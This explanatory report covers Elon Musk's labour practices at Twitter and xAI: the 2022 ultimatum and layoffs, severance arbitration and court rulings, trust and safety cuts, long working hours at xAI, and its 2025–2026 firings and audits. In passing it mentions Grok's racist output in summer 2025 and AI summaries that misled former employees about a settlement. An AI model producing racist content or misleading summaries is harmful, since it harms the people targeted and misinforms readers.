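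In 2026 the Labour Court nevertheless found that Twitter had unfairly dismissed Rooney. It held that resignation is "not passive nor conveyed by silence", and that X had shown no basis in law or in Rooney's contract for treating an unticked box as notice. Nothing had obliged employees to opt in to jobs they already held. The court also thought the deadline was arbitrary. Twitter had financial difficulties, but no witness had explained why they required an answer within 46 hours, or why staff could not see the terms first.

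The Labour Court reduced the award to Rooney, a former X executive, by 63 per cent to €201,458, according to RTÉ's *Labour Court cut award to former X executive by 63%*. Most of Rooney's pay had come from shares and a bonus, which the court left out of its calculation, as O'Leary, Pollock and Graham (2026) explain in *Labour Court excludes discretionary bonus and loss of employee incentive scheme*.

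American arbitrators reached a similar conclusion in the cases of four employees who never answered the ultimatum. The employees argued that Twitter had terminated them and so owed them the severance it had promised before Musk's purchase. Claims Journal (2025) reported that all four won, citing a confidential memo by their lawyer, Shannon Liss-Riordan. However, arbitrators' decisions do not bind courts or other arbitrators.

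### The American severance suits

The people laid off on 4 November dispute how much severance Twitter owed them, not whether it dismissed them. Musk posted that departing staff were getting 50 per cent more severance than the law required, while their lawyers allege that this was a fraction of what Twitter's own severance plan had promised. Both claims can be true, because a company can promise more than the legal minimum. American law generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so three months' pay is 50 per cent more than that.

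Twitter first defended itself with the arbitration agreement that most employees had signed. In January 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the agreement bound five of them, so they had to bring their claims individually, Carrier Management (2023) reported. Companies like such agreements because few people will fight alone over a few months' pay, but Liss-Riordan signed up about 2,000 former employees. The employer must pay fees in each case, and a complaint filed that July accused Twitter of failing to turn up to the proceedings it had insisted on, according to Fortune (2023). *Musk's X Corp. Resists Twitter Layoff Battles as Risks Spread* (Bennett, 2025) reported that by May 2025 former employees were asking judges to force the company into arbitration.

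Liss-Riordan had completed more than 145 arbitrations by then. She told a judge that the workers had won nearly all of them, with awards from $100,000 to millions of dollars. She represents the workers, and her count is hard to check because the rulings are confidential, but she gave it in open court with X as the opposing party. In her earlier memo, she estimated that her first 20 wins had cost the company at least twice the disputed severance, including interest, fees and legal costs.

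The company has done better in court. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action seeking $500 million for thousands of former staff. The two plaintiffs appealed, and in August 2025 the press reported a tentative settlement. Two months later they disavowed it, complaining that press coverage and AI summaries had misled former colleagues into expecting money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Workers Disavow Tentative Settlement in Severance Row* (2025). The appeals court let them drop the case in December, and in January 2026 their former law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight (2026), continued the claims with new plaintiffs. In September a federal court in Delaware sent another suit for over $500 million to arbitration, according to Morse's *X Wins Arbitration Bid In $500M Severance Suit* (2026).

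On 13 October 2026, Atkins (2026) reported in *X, Musk Reach Fresh Deal In Twitter Severance Class Action* that X and Musk had reached a new agreement to resolve a proposed class action over severance. The deal needs a judge's approval, and the previous one failed. Nearly four years after the layoffs, the employees with the largest individual claims had mostly settled, but many others were still waiting.

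### Trust and safety

A social network's trust and safety team deals with harmful content. Moderators judge posts that users report, policy staff write the rules, and engineers build software that finds spam, threats or images of child abuse before anyone reports them.

The first round of layoffs largely spared Twitter's trust and safety department. Yoel Roth, who ran it, tweeted on 4 November that about 15 per cent of its staff had lost their jobs, compared with half of the company, and that the front-line moderators were the least affected. Roth resigned six days later.

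The cuts went much deeper afterwards. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published figures it had demanded from the company. Between the takeover and the end of May 2023, trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30 per cent worldwide. Trust and safety engineers fell from 279 to 55, and directly employed moderators from 107 to 51. X also told the regulator that it had become 20 per cent slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75 per cent slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. The figures are fairly credible because X supplied them itself and they reflect badly on it.

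The loss of engineers probably matters more than the overall 30 per cent reduction. A department that loses a tenth of its moderators answers roughly a tenth fewer reports. If it loses four-fifths of its engineers, their filters keep working for a while, but few people are left to adapt them when abusers change their methods or the company launches a product the filters weren't designed for. Grok, which arrived on the network that November, was such a product, and X's safety staff later warned about it.

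### What happened to the service

Twitter became less reliable for a time, though it avoided the collapse that many former employees had expected within weeks. The New York Times reported that NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022.

In December 2022 Musk wanted to close a server centre in Sacramento to save money. According to Isaacson's biography, a manager told him that moving the servers safely would take six to nine months. Musk gave her 90 days, then lost patience, drove to the site just before Christmas and started unplugging the machines with a few relatives and colleagues. They moved hundreds of server racks within days. As at the battery line in Nevada, the expert's estimate was far too long, at least for the physical move.

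But nobody had told Musk that Twitter's software contained some 70,000 references to Sacramento, and the service was unstable for the next two months. He later admitted that the closure was a mistake, and in an April 2023 interview he called it "catastrophic" (Gordon, 2023, *Elon Musk reveals the ‘biggest crisis’ he’s faced in his 6 months*). He had applied step two of his method, deletion, to a system whose connections few people understood, weeks after getting rid of many of the people who might have understood them.

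Twitter also released features quickly. The Verge reported in October 2022 that Musk had given a team until 7 November to start selling verification, the blue tick that had shown an account was authentic, or lose their jobs. The team launched it on 9 November, less than two weeks after getting the deadline. Pranksters paid $8 each to impersonate companies. One, posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly, announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales two days after the launch and brought the product back about a month later, in December, with more checks.

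The damage was greatest in advertising. In July 2023 Musk wrote that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that cash flow was still negative. The staff cuts cannot account for all of that decline, since advertisers were leaving because they feared looser content rules, which Musk would have introduced regardless of staff size. But the cuts made it harder to reassure advertisers, because Twitter had lost many of the people who could have explained how it would keep brands away from racist posts.

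### Was Twitter overstaffed?

Musk told the BBC (2023) in an April 2023 interview that Twitter would have gone bankrupt if it had not cut costs immediately, and that "if the whole ship sinks then nobody's got a job". He said the company had negative cash flow of $3 billion and could have survived only four months, Toh and Liu reported. By the time of the interview, he thought it was "roughly break-even".

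Twitter was in trouble before Musk arrived. Wegman testified that the old management had planned to cut about 14 per cent of the workforce in 2022. An accounting director told the Irish court that revenue was falling and the company was making an operating loss. The network has since kept running for years, with hundreds of millions of users, on less than a fifth of its former staff, so it is hard to argue that it needed them all. It has also added features, although Grok's engineers have done some of that work since the 2025 merger with xAI.

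The emergency is a less convincing reason because Musk had caused part of it. Fortune (2023) attributes the cash shortage to lost advertising, due partly to uncertainty about the new owner, and to $1.5 billion a year in interest on debt he had added to the company to buy it. If his figure of $3 billion included the interest, the purchase accounted for half of it. Three months after claiming the company was near break-even, he reported that cash was still flowing out.

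Keeping a website running is also a low bar. Many of the people Musk dismissed sold advertising, dealt with regulators, wrote policies or looked for abuse, and a company can stop doing those things for a long time before its users notice. The financial consequences come later, from advertisers, regulators and arbitrators. Musk also didn't find out who was unnecessary before he made the cuts. Bloomberg reported that within days of the layoffs, Twitter was asking dozens of the people it had dismissed to come back.

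Twitter was probably overstaffed, and by more than its old managers believed. It is much less clear that it had 6,000 too many employees, or that Musk needed to remove them in a few months by methods that led to years of legal disputes. A slower cut would have cost more in wages, and Musk thought he could not afford one because he estimated that the company had four months of cash.

### The same email in Washington

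In January 2025 Musk began leading a US government cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency. On 28 January more than two million federal workers received an email titled "Fork in the Road". They had until 6 February to choose between leaving with about eight months' pay and working in the office five days a week, according to *Elon Musk takes the return to office to new extremes* (Berger, 2025). This time workers who didn't reply would stay, and those who wanted to leave had to reply with the word "resign". About 75,000 people took this first offer. On 22 February the government's personnel office asked every worker to list about five things they had accomplished in the past week, much as Musk had required weekly updates from Twitter's engineers. Musk posted that he would treat failure to respond as a resignation. The personnel office soon told agencies that replies were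 voluntary, then asked for the lists every week, and dropped the practice in August after Musk had left. The White House maintained that all of Trump's executive actions were lawful. Liss-Riordan, who was by then filing a case against X every week, told Bennett that Twitter had been the "beta test".

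## What are the hours, deadlines and office rules inside xAI?

At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted xAI's group chat that the team would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. He had used the same two words in his ultimatum to Twitter's staff a year earlier. Toby Pohlen, a researcher who co-founded xAI, described the message on X in 2026, after leaving the company, and Business Insider covered his post in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out*. Unlike the demand at Twitter, this one had a time limit, and Pohlen mentioned no threat of dismissal.

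### The 36-hour launch

When the text arrived, Pohlen wrote, xAI had only a "somewhat fine-tuned base model and a half-baked UI". The team divided up the work, and by the following evening xAI had announced Grok. Pohlen remembered "a day and a half of straight coding and shipping" without drugs or even caffeine.

Musk's public announcement left the team little room to miss the date. On the day of his text, he said on X that xAI was about to release its first product to a limited group, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI*, which puts the launch on 4 November.

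In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI called Grok a "very early beta product" and the best the company could do with two months of training. A limited number of people in the United States could try it after joining a waitlist. The announcement is dated 3 November, but TechCrunch reported that xAI published it early on Sunday, 5 November, so the technical details came out after the launch.

xAI did the slow work of building the model before the 36 hours began. It had finished a smaller prototype in August and spent about two months improving on it. The resulting model, Grok-1, scored 59 per cent on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that xAI graded by hand, compared with 55 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 68 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. That was a respectable result for a company eight months old, and the sprint did not contribute to it.

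Most of the remaining work suited a sprint. If a button fails for a few testers on a waitlist, an engineer can fix it the next morning. Finding out how a model responds to dangerous requests is harder to do in a day and a half, and xAI was advertising that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. At launch, xAI published scores for mathematics, general knowledge and programming. It wrote that it would "work towards" reliable safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

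Pohlen concluded that companies should "grind with purpose". He thought a small, skilled and motivated team could beat much bigger companies when both the goal and the means of reaching it were "crystal clear". The Grok launch met that condition because everyone knew what had to be working by the next evening, but in research people often don't know which approach will work until they have tried several.

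He also wrote, "Never grind to show off; never work late to be seen," and told readers not to confuse pain with progress. When he left xAI in February 2026, he said he was looking forward to, among other things, sleeping for more than eight hours.

### Bunk beds and a Cybertruck

Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at xAI, described ordinary days there in a podcast interview in January 2026. Nobody assigned him tasks on his first day, and he had to find something useful to do. He said that people settled questions by walking over to each other's desks, and that the company hardly wrote internal documents because everything changed too fast. Some managers had more than a hundred people under them and still wrote code. One group worked out of a "war room" for over four months, outgrew it, and moved into the gym. There were tents, sleeping pods and bunk beds for nights during a big push.

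Ghori enjoyed this, as a confident engineer might. He could pick his own problem and start on it without asking three departments. xAI promises much the same when recruiting. In 2024 it advertised for a *Hardcore Engineer* on the team that builds the systems for the first stage of training, and told applicants that leadership went to people who showed initiative and consistently delivered excellence. But it's hard for engineers without assigned tasks to tell when the day's work is done.

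Ghori also mentioned an estimate that each change to the company's main body of code was worth about $2.5 million, so someone who made five in a day added $12.5 million. The estimate can only be an average, since a change can be anything from a corrected typo to a breakthrough. Anyone who took it seriously would have a reason to split one change into several.

Ghori's best-known story is about a colleague named Tyler, who worked on xAI's GPUs. Musk offered Tyler a Cybertruck, Tesla's electric pickup, if he could start a training run on a new batch of the chips within 24 hours. "We were training that night. He got the Cybertruck," Ghori said, according to TeslaMagz.

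The bet was well designed. Tyler and Musk could both see whether the run had started, and new GPUs earn nothing while idle. If there were 10,000 GPUs, each renting for $2 an hour, a day's delay would waste $480,000, several times the price of the truck. Engineers can also stop a training run and restart it fairly easily if something is wrong. Ghori did not say how well the run went after the first night.

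In July 2025, shortly before the launch of Grok 4, a photograph of tents in an office spread on X as a picture of xAI. It spread again that October, when one post of it had about 2.5 million views. DigitEYE India's *Did xAI employees set up tents inside office* (2025) traced the denials and rated the claim totally false. Greg Yang, an xAI co-founder, had replied in July that the picture was not of their office and that "we have way more tents". Raman Khatri, an employee, made the same joke in October. Ghori's description three months later suggests that Yang and Khatri were only partly joking.

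### Why some of them like it

In November 2025 Parsa Tajik posted that he had left xAI's office after working 36 hours without sleep. He wrote that he was "dead" but "super energized" and grateful to be on the team, and he wished everyone a happy Thanksgiving. Thubron noted in *xAI employee praised by collegues for working 36 hours without sleep* that most of the friendly replies came from colleagues. One of them, Ayush Jaiswal, wrote that work-life balance was great and that xAI recommended it to all its competitors. Musk replied with a crying-laughing emoji.

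Tajik's reasons were more personal than the mission. He wrote in a follow-up that years of long hours had taken him from nearly being homeless in 2020 to a job at xAI. One critic replied that wrecking your health for someone who would replace you in a heartbeat was "not a flex". That is a fair description of the risk, but Tajik had already gained a good deal from taking it.

Giri Kuncoro, an infrastructure engineer who had come from TikTok, posted in March 2026 that it was 5:30 a.m. and he had just closed his laptop after 19 hours. It was his longest day at xAI so far, and he had "never felt more alive". In another post, quoted in Business Today's *‘Never felt more alive’* (2026), he wrote that he was still at the office with his teammates at 9 p.m. on his first day and was looking forward to a Saturday hackathon in London that week. He said he loved the "high energy and intensity".

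Money is another reason, although neither man mentioned it. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, discussed AI start-ups in general in *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025). He argued that few people would work more than 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than they could earn in 40, but most would do it for one to three years if they could then leave with $10 million. xAI's engineers receive shares, and the company's valuation more than tripled in the eleven months between its merger with X and its sale to SpaceX.

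### How far to trust the posts

Posts by proud employees are not a representative sample, because an engineer who went home at seven has little reason to post about it. The posts also describe extremes. Kuncoro called his 19 hours his longest day at xAI, and neither he nor Tajik said how many hours he worked in a normal week. These posts therefore don't show that 36 hours without sleep is typical of xAI.

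Telepolis' *Elon Musk ma problem. Jego specjaliści uciekają jeden za drugim*, a Polish summary of reporting by The Information, says that more than 50 people had left since February 2026 and that some staff complained of an extreme pace, pressure and unrealistic deadlines. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Tech Bro Grudge Is Driving His Company Into Turmoil* reports that current and former employees of Musk's companies described punishing hours and sudden changes of plan to the Financial Times. Several blamed Musk's feud with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. One senior person who had recently left said Musk was "spending every waking moment" trying to put Altman out of business.

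These people are a selected sample too, since those who were content are less likely to call a reporter. But the two groups have opposite motives and still agree that people at xAI work very long hours against very short deadlines, though they disagree about whether that is good. Their agreement makes the long hours believable, even though nobody in either group has given an average. Pohlen is the most useful witness because he fits neither group. He praised the pace after he had left and no longer had to please Musk.

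### Musk moves back in

Musk spent much of early 2025 in Washington. In late May, after a data-centre failure had cut off many of X's users, he posted that he was "Back to spending 24/7 at work" and sleeping in conference, server and factory rooms. eWeek's *Elon Musk Returns to 24/7 Grind & Prioritizes X, xAI, Tesla, SpaceX* (2025) reported his complaint that X's backup systems should have taken over but hadn't. In July he described a slightly milder routine of working seven days a week and sleeping in the office if his young children were away. He had talked the same way about his nights at Tesla's factory in 2018.

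*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said Musk had become a constant presence at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. The company advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer, and work regularly ran into nights and weekends. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

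The advice about holidays may reveal more about ordinary working life than any 36-hour shift, because it affected people who had posted nothing and covered the weeks before the launch of Grok 4 in July. It also seems at odds with xAI's *Careers* page, where the company promises flexible vacation and writes: "We work hard but avoid burnout. Take time off when you need it." Both could be accurate if managers approve holidays freely outside launch seasons, though xAI launches products so often that those seasons may take up most of the year.

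Musk's presence also changed what the long hours were for. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which counted how long people spent talking to Grok. Engineers working late while he slept at the office probably had little doubt that he wanted them to raise it.

### A new model every month

In June 2026 Musk promised that the company would release a new model "trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to JawaPos (2026), an Indonesian newspaper that drew on Business Insider.

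The hardest part of the promise is training each model "from scratch." Companies often improve a chatbot by giving an existing model more post-training, which is much quicker than also repeating the long first stage of training. xAI therefore could not build large models one after another at that rate, and would have to start each one before the last was finished. If the first stage took three months, and post-training and tests took one more, four models would be under way at any time. xAI could also keep the promise more cheaply with smaller models, which train faster.

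Computers can run four jobs at once continuously, but the people who finish the models, test them and prepare the launch would have a deadline every month. They would have no quiet period afterwards to catch up on sleep or fix rushed work, whereas the 36 hours in 2023 were bearable partly because they ended.

Musk added staff from his other businesses, as he had when he brought Tesla engineers to Twitter. He said that a few dozen of the best engineers from Starship and from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, were spending most of their time on AI, and that the models were improving much faster mainly because of them. Engineers from Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had agreed that month to buy for $60 billion, were also helping. Musk can reassign engineers whom a rival laboratory would have to hire from other companies, though Starship and Starlink presumably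 had work for them too.

When Musk made the promise, Grok 4.5 was in private testing inside Tesla and SpaceX, which suggests some caution. Thousands of employees could find its faults before the public did, but how much that helps depends on how long the testing lasts and whether anyone delays a launch because of it.

The release dates Musk announces are also not always firm. On 18 October 2025 he said that xAI would release an early version of Grokipedia, its alternative to Wikipedia, in two days. He then postponed the release to "purge out the propaganda", according to DigitEYE India. Staff had presumably still worked towards the original date.

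### Office rules and monitoring

xAI's written rules on attendance are milder than Musk's emails at Tesla and Twitter. The company has offices in Palo Alto, Seattle, Tennessee and London, and on its careers page it says only that it prioritises in-person work. In xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for engineers who train Grok on scientific and professional tasks, applicants learn that the team "usually works from the office 5 days a week" but allows days at home when required. They should live near Palo Alto or be willing to move there. The salary is between $180,000 and $440,000, plus shares.

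The rules vary from team to team. In July 2026 the job site Welcome to the Jungle listed one xAI position in Palo Alto as five days a week in the office and another, at the same salary, as two to five days. In Duke Capital Partners' listing *Technical Recruiter*, xAI advertised an in-person recruiting job in Palo Alto or New York for someone with "a strong sense of urgency" who also preserved quality and judgement.

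None of these advertisements gives a number of hours, though some start-ups do give one. Rilla, an AI company in New York, told applicants not to bother unless they were excited about working roughly 70 hours a week, according to Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" schedule*. Someone who read only xAI's advertisements would expect a fairly ordinary office job at a high salary, but applicants have almost certainly heard of Elon Musk.

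The AI tutors have worked under closer supervision. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told them to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time and can record which websites and applications a person uses. Some tutors objected to having it on their own computers. Engineers have instead had to submit weekly accounts of their work.

Software of this kind is no longer unusual at AI companies. In April 2026, Meta began installing a program on its American employees' work computers that records their mouse movements and keystrokes (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta says it wants examples that AI can learn from to use a computer. This may not reassure employees, since better examples will reduce the company's need for people to do the same work.

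### Hours at other AI companies

Engineers who leave xAI for a rival may still work long hours. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises interviews with current and former workers at several AI companies, which the BBC published in August 2026. Some from OpenAI and Anthropic said that big development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Neither company responded to the BBC.

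A former technical employee of OpenAI described normal weeks as well, which makes the account more informative than any of the posts from xAI. They worked at least 70 hours most weeks, often going in on a Saturday or Sunday "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". OpenAI held regular crisis meetings, and "super cut-throat" performance reviews could lead to sudden layoffs. They now work 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except before a release.

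| Company | Hours | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 36 hours without sleep, on one occasion | Named employee, on X |
| xAI | 19 hours in one day, his longest there | Named employee, on X |
| OpenAI | At least 70 a week, most weeks | One former employee, anonymous |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | More than 90 a week during pushes | Some current and former employees |
| Google, Gemini team | 60 a week, as a recommendation | Co-founder Sergey Brin, to staff |
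| Rilla | About 70 a week | Job advertisement |

The table doesn't show who works hardest, because xAI's figures are for single shifts and the others are for weeks. A person could stay up for 36 hours once a year and otherwise keep office hours. The table does show that long hours are not unique to xAI.

Start-ups use "996" to mean working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, for a total of 72 hours. The pattern comes from Chinese technology companies, and China's highest court and labour ministry declared it illegal in 2021. American founders have since adopted it, partly, Nolan reports, to keep pace with Chinese competitors. Cognition, which makes an AI programmer called Devin, expects more than 80 hours a week. Its chief executive wrote that many of its staff "literally live where we work" and that the company tells applicants this in advance. But the employees it had just acquired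 with another start-up, Windsurf, had not signed up for these conditions, much like Twitter's staff in 2022.

Orosz attributes the hours to a belief that the first company to build an AI as capable as people will win everything, so a few exhausting months now are worth more than any number of calm years later. He doubts this and points out that the months have already become years. He expects more sick leave, lower productivity and more resignations, and notes that such hours exclude good candidates who have children or a long commute. His evidence that long hours don't guarantee success is weaker, since it comes from two struggling companies that might have done no better with shorter hours. One makes Devin, which was among the AI tools that respondents to his 2025 survey mentioned least. The other, an advertising start-up that demanded seven-day weeks, was turning into an ordinary agency.

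Sudden reassignment also happens outside Musk's companies. Meta workers told the BBC that the company moved people onto AI teams with so little warning that they called it being "drafted". A former employee said anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has since reportedly softened the practice.

Much of what people call hardcore at xAI is therefore common in the industry. xAI differs mostly in Musk's own involvement. He texts the whole team in the middle of the night, sleeps at the office, has bet a truck on a training run, and can move engineers over from SpaceX. xAI's staff are also unusually open about their hours. Tajik announced under his own name that he had gone 36 hours without sleep, and presented it as something to be thankful for. The former OpenAI employee who told the BBC about 70-hour weeks spoke anonymously and described them as a problem.

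## How does xAI fire people?

In September 2025 xAI dismissed about a third of its human data team in one evening, its largest known round of firings. The team was the company's biggest. Its roughly 1,500 AI tutors, some of them contractors, earned $35 to $65 an hour. Almost all public information about that week comes from Business Insider, whose reporters saw leaked messages and spoke to workers. Other outlets repeated the story, so their agreement adds little evidence.

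### A week in September

xAI started with the managers, closing the Slack accounts of at least nine senior people over the weekend of 6 and 7 September. Many of them had still been posting there on the Friday. According to Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*, one of the nine or more supervised the other managers and had previously worked on data labelling for Tesla's Autopilot driving software. xAI did not explain the closures. Al-Sibai wondered whether the company was punishing the managers for Grok's racist output that summer or shrinking the team, but had no evidence for either.

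The following week, supervisors called tutors in one at a time and asked what they were working on and how they added value to xAI. They also asked some tutors what their colleagues had contributed, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. One worker told Business Insider that the meetings caused a "sense of panic".

On the night of Thursday 11 September, xAI told the team to prepare for a reorganisation. It told some members to stop their work and, by Friday morning, complete a series of tests that would determine their future roles. Workers said the order came from Diego Pasini, the team's new leader. He had joined xAI only that January, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*.

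Some of the tests covered science, coding, finance and medicine. Others dealt with Grok itself, including its "personality and model behaviour". One category, called "shitposters and doomscrollers", was presumably for people who knew internet humour well. Other tests covered safety work, such as red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. xAI ran some tests on CodeSignal, a service for assessing job candidates, and others on Google Forms. More than 200 workers acknowledged the message with a green tick, and more than 100 replied with questions or concerns.

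The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reports that xAI emailed at least 500 people to tell them that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions" and that their employment would end. xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but cut off their access to its systems at once. The tutors' main Slack channel fell from more than 1,500 members on Friday afternoon to just over 1,000 by the evening, and the number was still falling.

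A tutor paid until 30 November received about eleven weeks' wages without working, close to the three months' pay that Musk had offered at Twitter. Tutors whose contracts ended sooner may have received less.

### What were the tests for?

xAI wrote in the dismissal email that it had decided on the cuts "after a thorough review". But the tests were due on Friday morning and the emails went out that night. A computer can mark a programming exercise in seconds, but somebody has to read an answer about Grok's personality. Either xAI's reviewers got through the answers very quickly, or the company had made most of its choices before it set the tests. The one-to-one meetings could have helped it do so. xAI has not explained how it used the results, or what happened to people who missed the deadline.

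The company had also just removed the managers who knew the tutors' work best. Without them, a written test may have looked like the fairest way to choose, and a quiet tutor could do well on it without having a friend in management. But the test arrived at night and was due the next morning, so the results also depended on who was free. A good tutor with a sick child or a second job could easily do badly.

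xAI's stated reason for the cuts was a move from generalist tutors to specialists. When asked for comment, it referred to a post on X in which it promised to increase its specialist team "by 10x", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). The post listed science, finance, medicine and safety among the fields in which it was hiring, The Week reported.

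The reason is believable, because as a chatbot improves, its remaining mistakes become harder for a layperson to see. Anyone can tell that an answer is rude, but noticing that a recommended dose is slightly too high takes medical training. The tests also suggest that xAI thought some of its generalists might qualify for the new jobs.

It is less clear that xAI carried out the plan. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had paused hiring specialists to train Grok while continuing to recruit elsewhere. The article appeared on a minor investment site, and a pause after nine months could mean that xAI had found enough people. xAI has not said how many specialists it hired in those nine months.

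### The February reorganisation

In 2026 the departures reached xAI's top researchers. On 11 February, days after two co-founders had left, Musk told a staff meeting that he was dividing the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He then published the whole meeting on X.

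Musk presented the departures as part of a planned reorganisation and told staff that some people are better suited to the early stage of a company than to the later ones. Fortune (2026), citing a New York Times report of these comments, considered them an attempt to play down a brain drain.

Musk's explanation is partly true. People who enjoy working without job descriptions or written plans often dislike what the company becomes as it grows. But the explanation does not fit Toby Pohlen, the co-founder who had praised the "grind" of Grok's first launch. xAI had just put him in charge of Macrohard, one of the four areas, and probably would not have done so if it thought he was suited only to an earlier stage. He left within weeks, and by mid-March the company had reportedly paused the project.

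Musk's explanation also doesn't make clear whether he fired people or they resigned. He spoke as if the company had outgrown them, which sounds like a dismissal, but several of xAI's researchers could have found another job within days and may have resigned. Nobody has published a count of the people he fired in February.

### Auditors from Tesla and SpaceX

A month later Musk was unhappy with xAI's coding product, which lagged behind Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Financial Times reported on 13 March that he had sent "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the company. They dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate, according to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* adds that the fixers were evaluating the technical teams. The number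 of people dismissed and the standard the fixers applied are unknown.

Two more co-founders, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, left at about the same time. *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* (Curry, 2026) cites a Financial Times account that Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after being blamed for the coding product. Curry calls the two departures resignations, whereas Reuters describes the co-founders as pushed out. Both descriptions could be fair, because a chief executive who blames a senior researcher for a failure can expect the researcher to resign without being fired.

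Auditors from Musk's other companies have no friends on the teams to protect and no past decisions to defend, and after years under Musk they know what he expects. Some also know AI well, such as Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI software at Tesla and whom Musk moved over to restart Macrohard. But managers from a factory or a launch site are used to seeing results within days. An AI researcher can spend three months on an idea that fails, learn something useful from it, and have little to show an auditor who arrives in the second month.

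### The warning about wasted chips

In August 2026, Musk threatened in a group chat with hundreds of engineers to dismiss anyone who wasted GPUs. He called this "a betrayal of your team", according to TechRadar. He also renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and began demanding that selected engineers explain each week what they were doing and how much computing power they were using. The New York Times published the messages on 23 November.

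By then SpaceX was renting computing power to rival AI companies, so wasted chips meant lost revenue. Anthropic alone was reportedly paying about $3.1 billion a month. IBTimes UK reports that Musk cared more about the revenue from each GPU than about Grok's benchmark scores. It is reasonable to ask what an engineer's experiment is for if it uses chips that a customer would pay for. A weekly account of chip use is also a better measure than pages of printed code, because the engineer's manager can check it against the computers' records.

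Waste is hard to identify in research because most experiments fail, and afterwards a failed training run looks much like a pointless one. At SpaceX, Musk accepted exploding prototypes because engineers learned from them. The leaked part of his message to the AI engineers contained no such allowance, and an engineer who takes it literally will choose experiments that are sure to produce something presentable.

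The biggest waste may have come from how xAI planned its work and bought its equipment, rather than from its engineers. According to internal documents described by the New York Times, the company had used less than half of Colossus's available capacity in the previous year. Weekly reports from engineers would not fix that. Nobody has reported that Musk dismissed anyone under the warning.

### The image and video team

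Imagine, which makes pictures and videos from written descriptions, was one of the four areas Musk named in February. In March he promised on X that its next version would be epic and said the company was doubling down on it. According to unnamed sources cited by The Information, the division's president, Michael Nicolls, disbanded the team in November, and about 60 people lost their jobs within a week.

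The Argentine news site Infobae, summarising other outlets' accounts of the original story, reported that only a small group stayed to maintain Imagine, which remained available to users. SpaceX had not confirmed the cuts. Managers now preferred programming tools and Grok Bot, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, according to Infobae. Video also needs far more computing power than text, and Imagine trailed the best rival products in independent comparisons.

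These are ordinary reasons to close a project. OpenAI had shut down its own video tool, Sora, earlier in the year because of its computing costs. The team may also have seen the decision coming, since it had already had smaller cuts in previous months, according to one of the accounts Infobae used. But anyone who relied on Musk's promise in March saw the company do the opposite about eight months later.

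Reassignment was an alternative to dismissal. In September, when the division dropped its AI companions, it reportedly moved Tesla engineers from another project, Digital Optimus, to work on Grok itself. It isn't clear why it could not reassign more of the 60. Engineers who build video models share many skills with those who build chatbots, and xAI was recruiting programmers throughout the year.

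### What Musk brought over from Twitter

Musk had used most of these methods at Twitter three years earlier.

| Method | Twitter | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one's worth at short notice | Engineers printed out recent code, then had to shred it | Tutors took tests overnight |
| Immediate loss of access | Some staff lost their accounts before official notice | Managers lost their Slack accounts over a weekend, and tutors lost access on receiving notice |
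| Judges from Musk's other companies | Tesla engineers reviewed the code | SpaceX and Tesla managers audited the technical teams |
| Weekly accounts of work | Engineers sent updates | Selected engineers explain their work and chip use |
| Company-wide ultimatum | Accept "hardcore" work or leave | None known |

The tests at xAI were an improvement on Twitter's printouts because they included questions about the jobs the company wanted to fill. Al-Sibai noted that the one-to-one meetings were closer to what Musk had done in Washington earlier in 2025, when federal workers had to account for their week.

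The audits also differ in whom Musk could blame for what they found. At Twitter, the Tesla engineers were examining a company that other people had built, so he could blame its former managers. By March 2026, he had been running xAI for three years. If many of its engineers were not good enough, xAI had hired them under his own management style, which was supposed to attract exceptional people and quickly weed out the rest.

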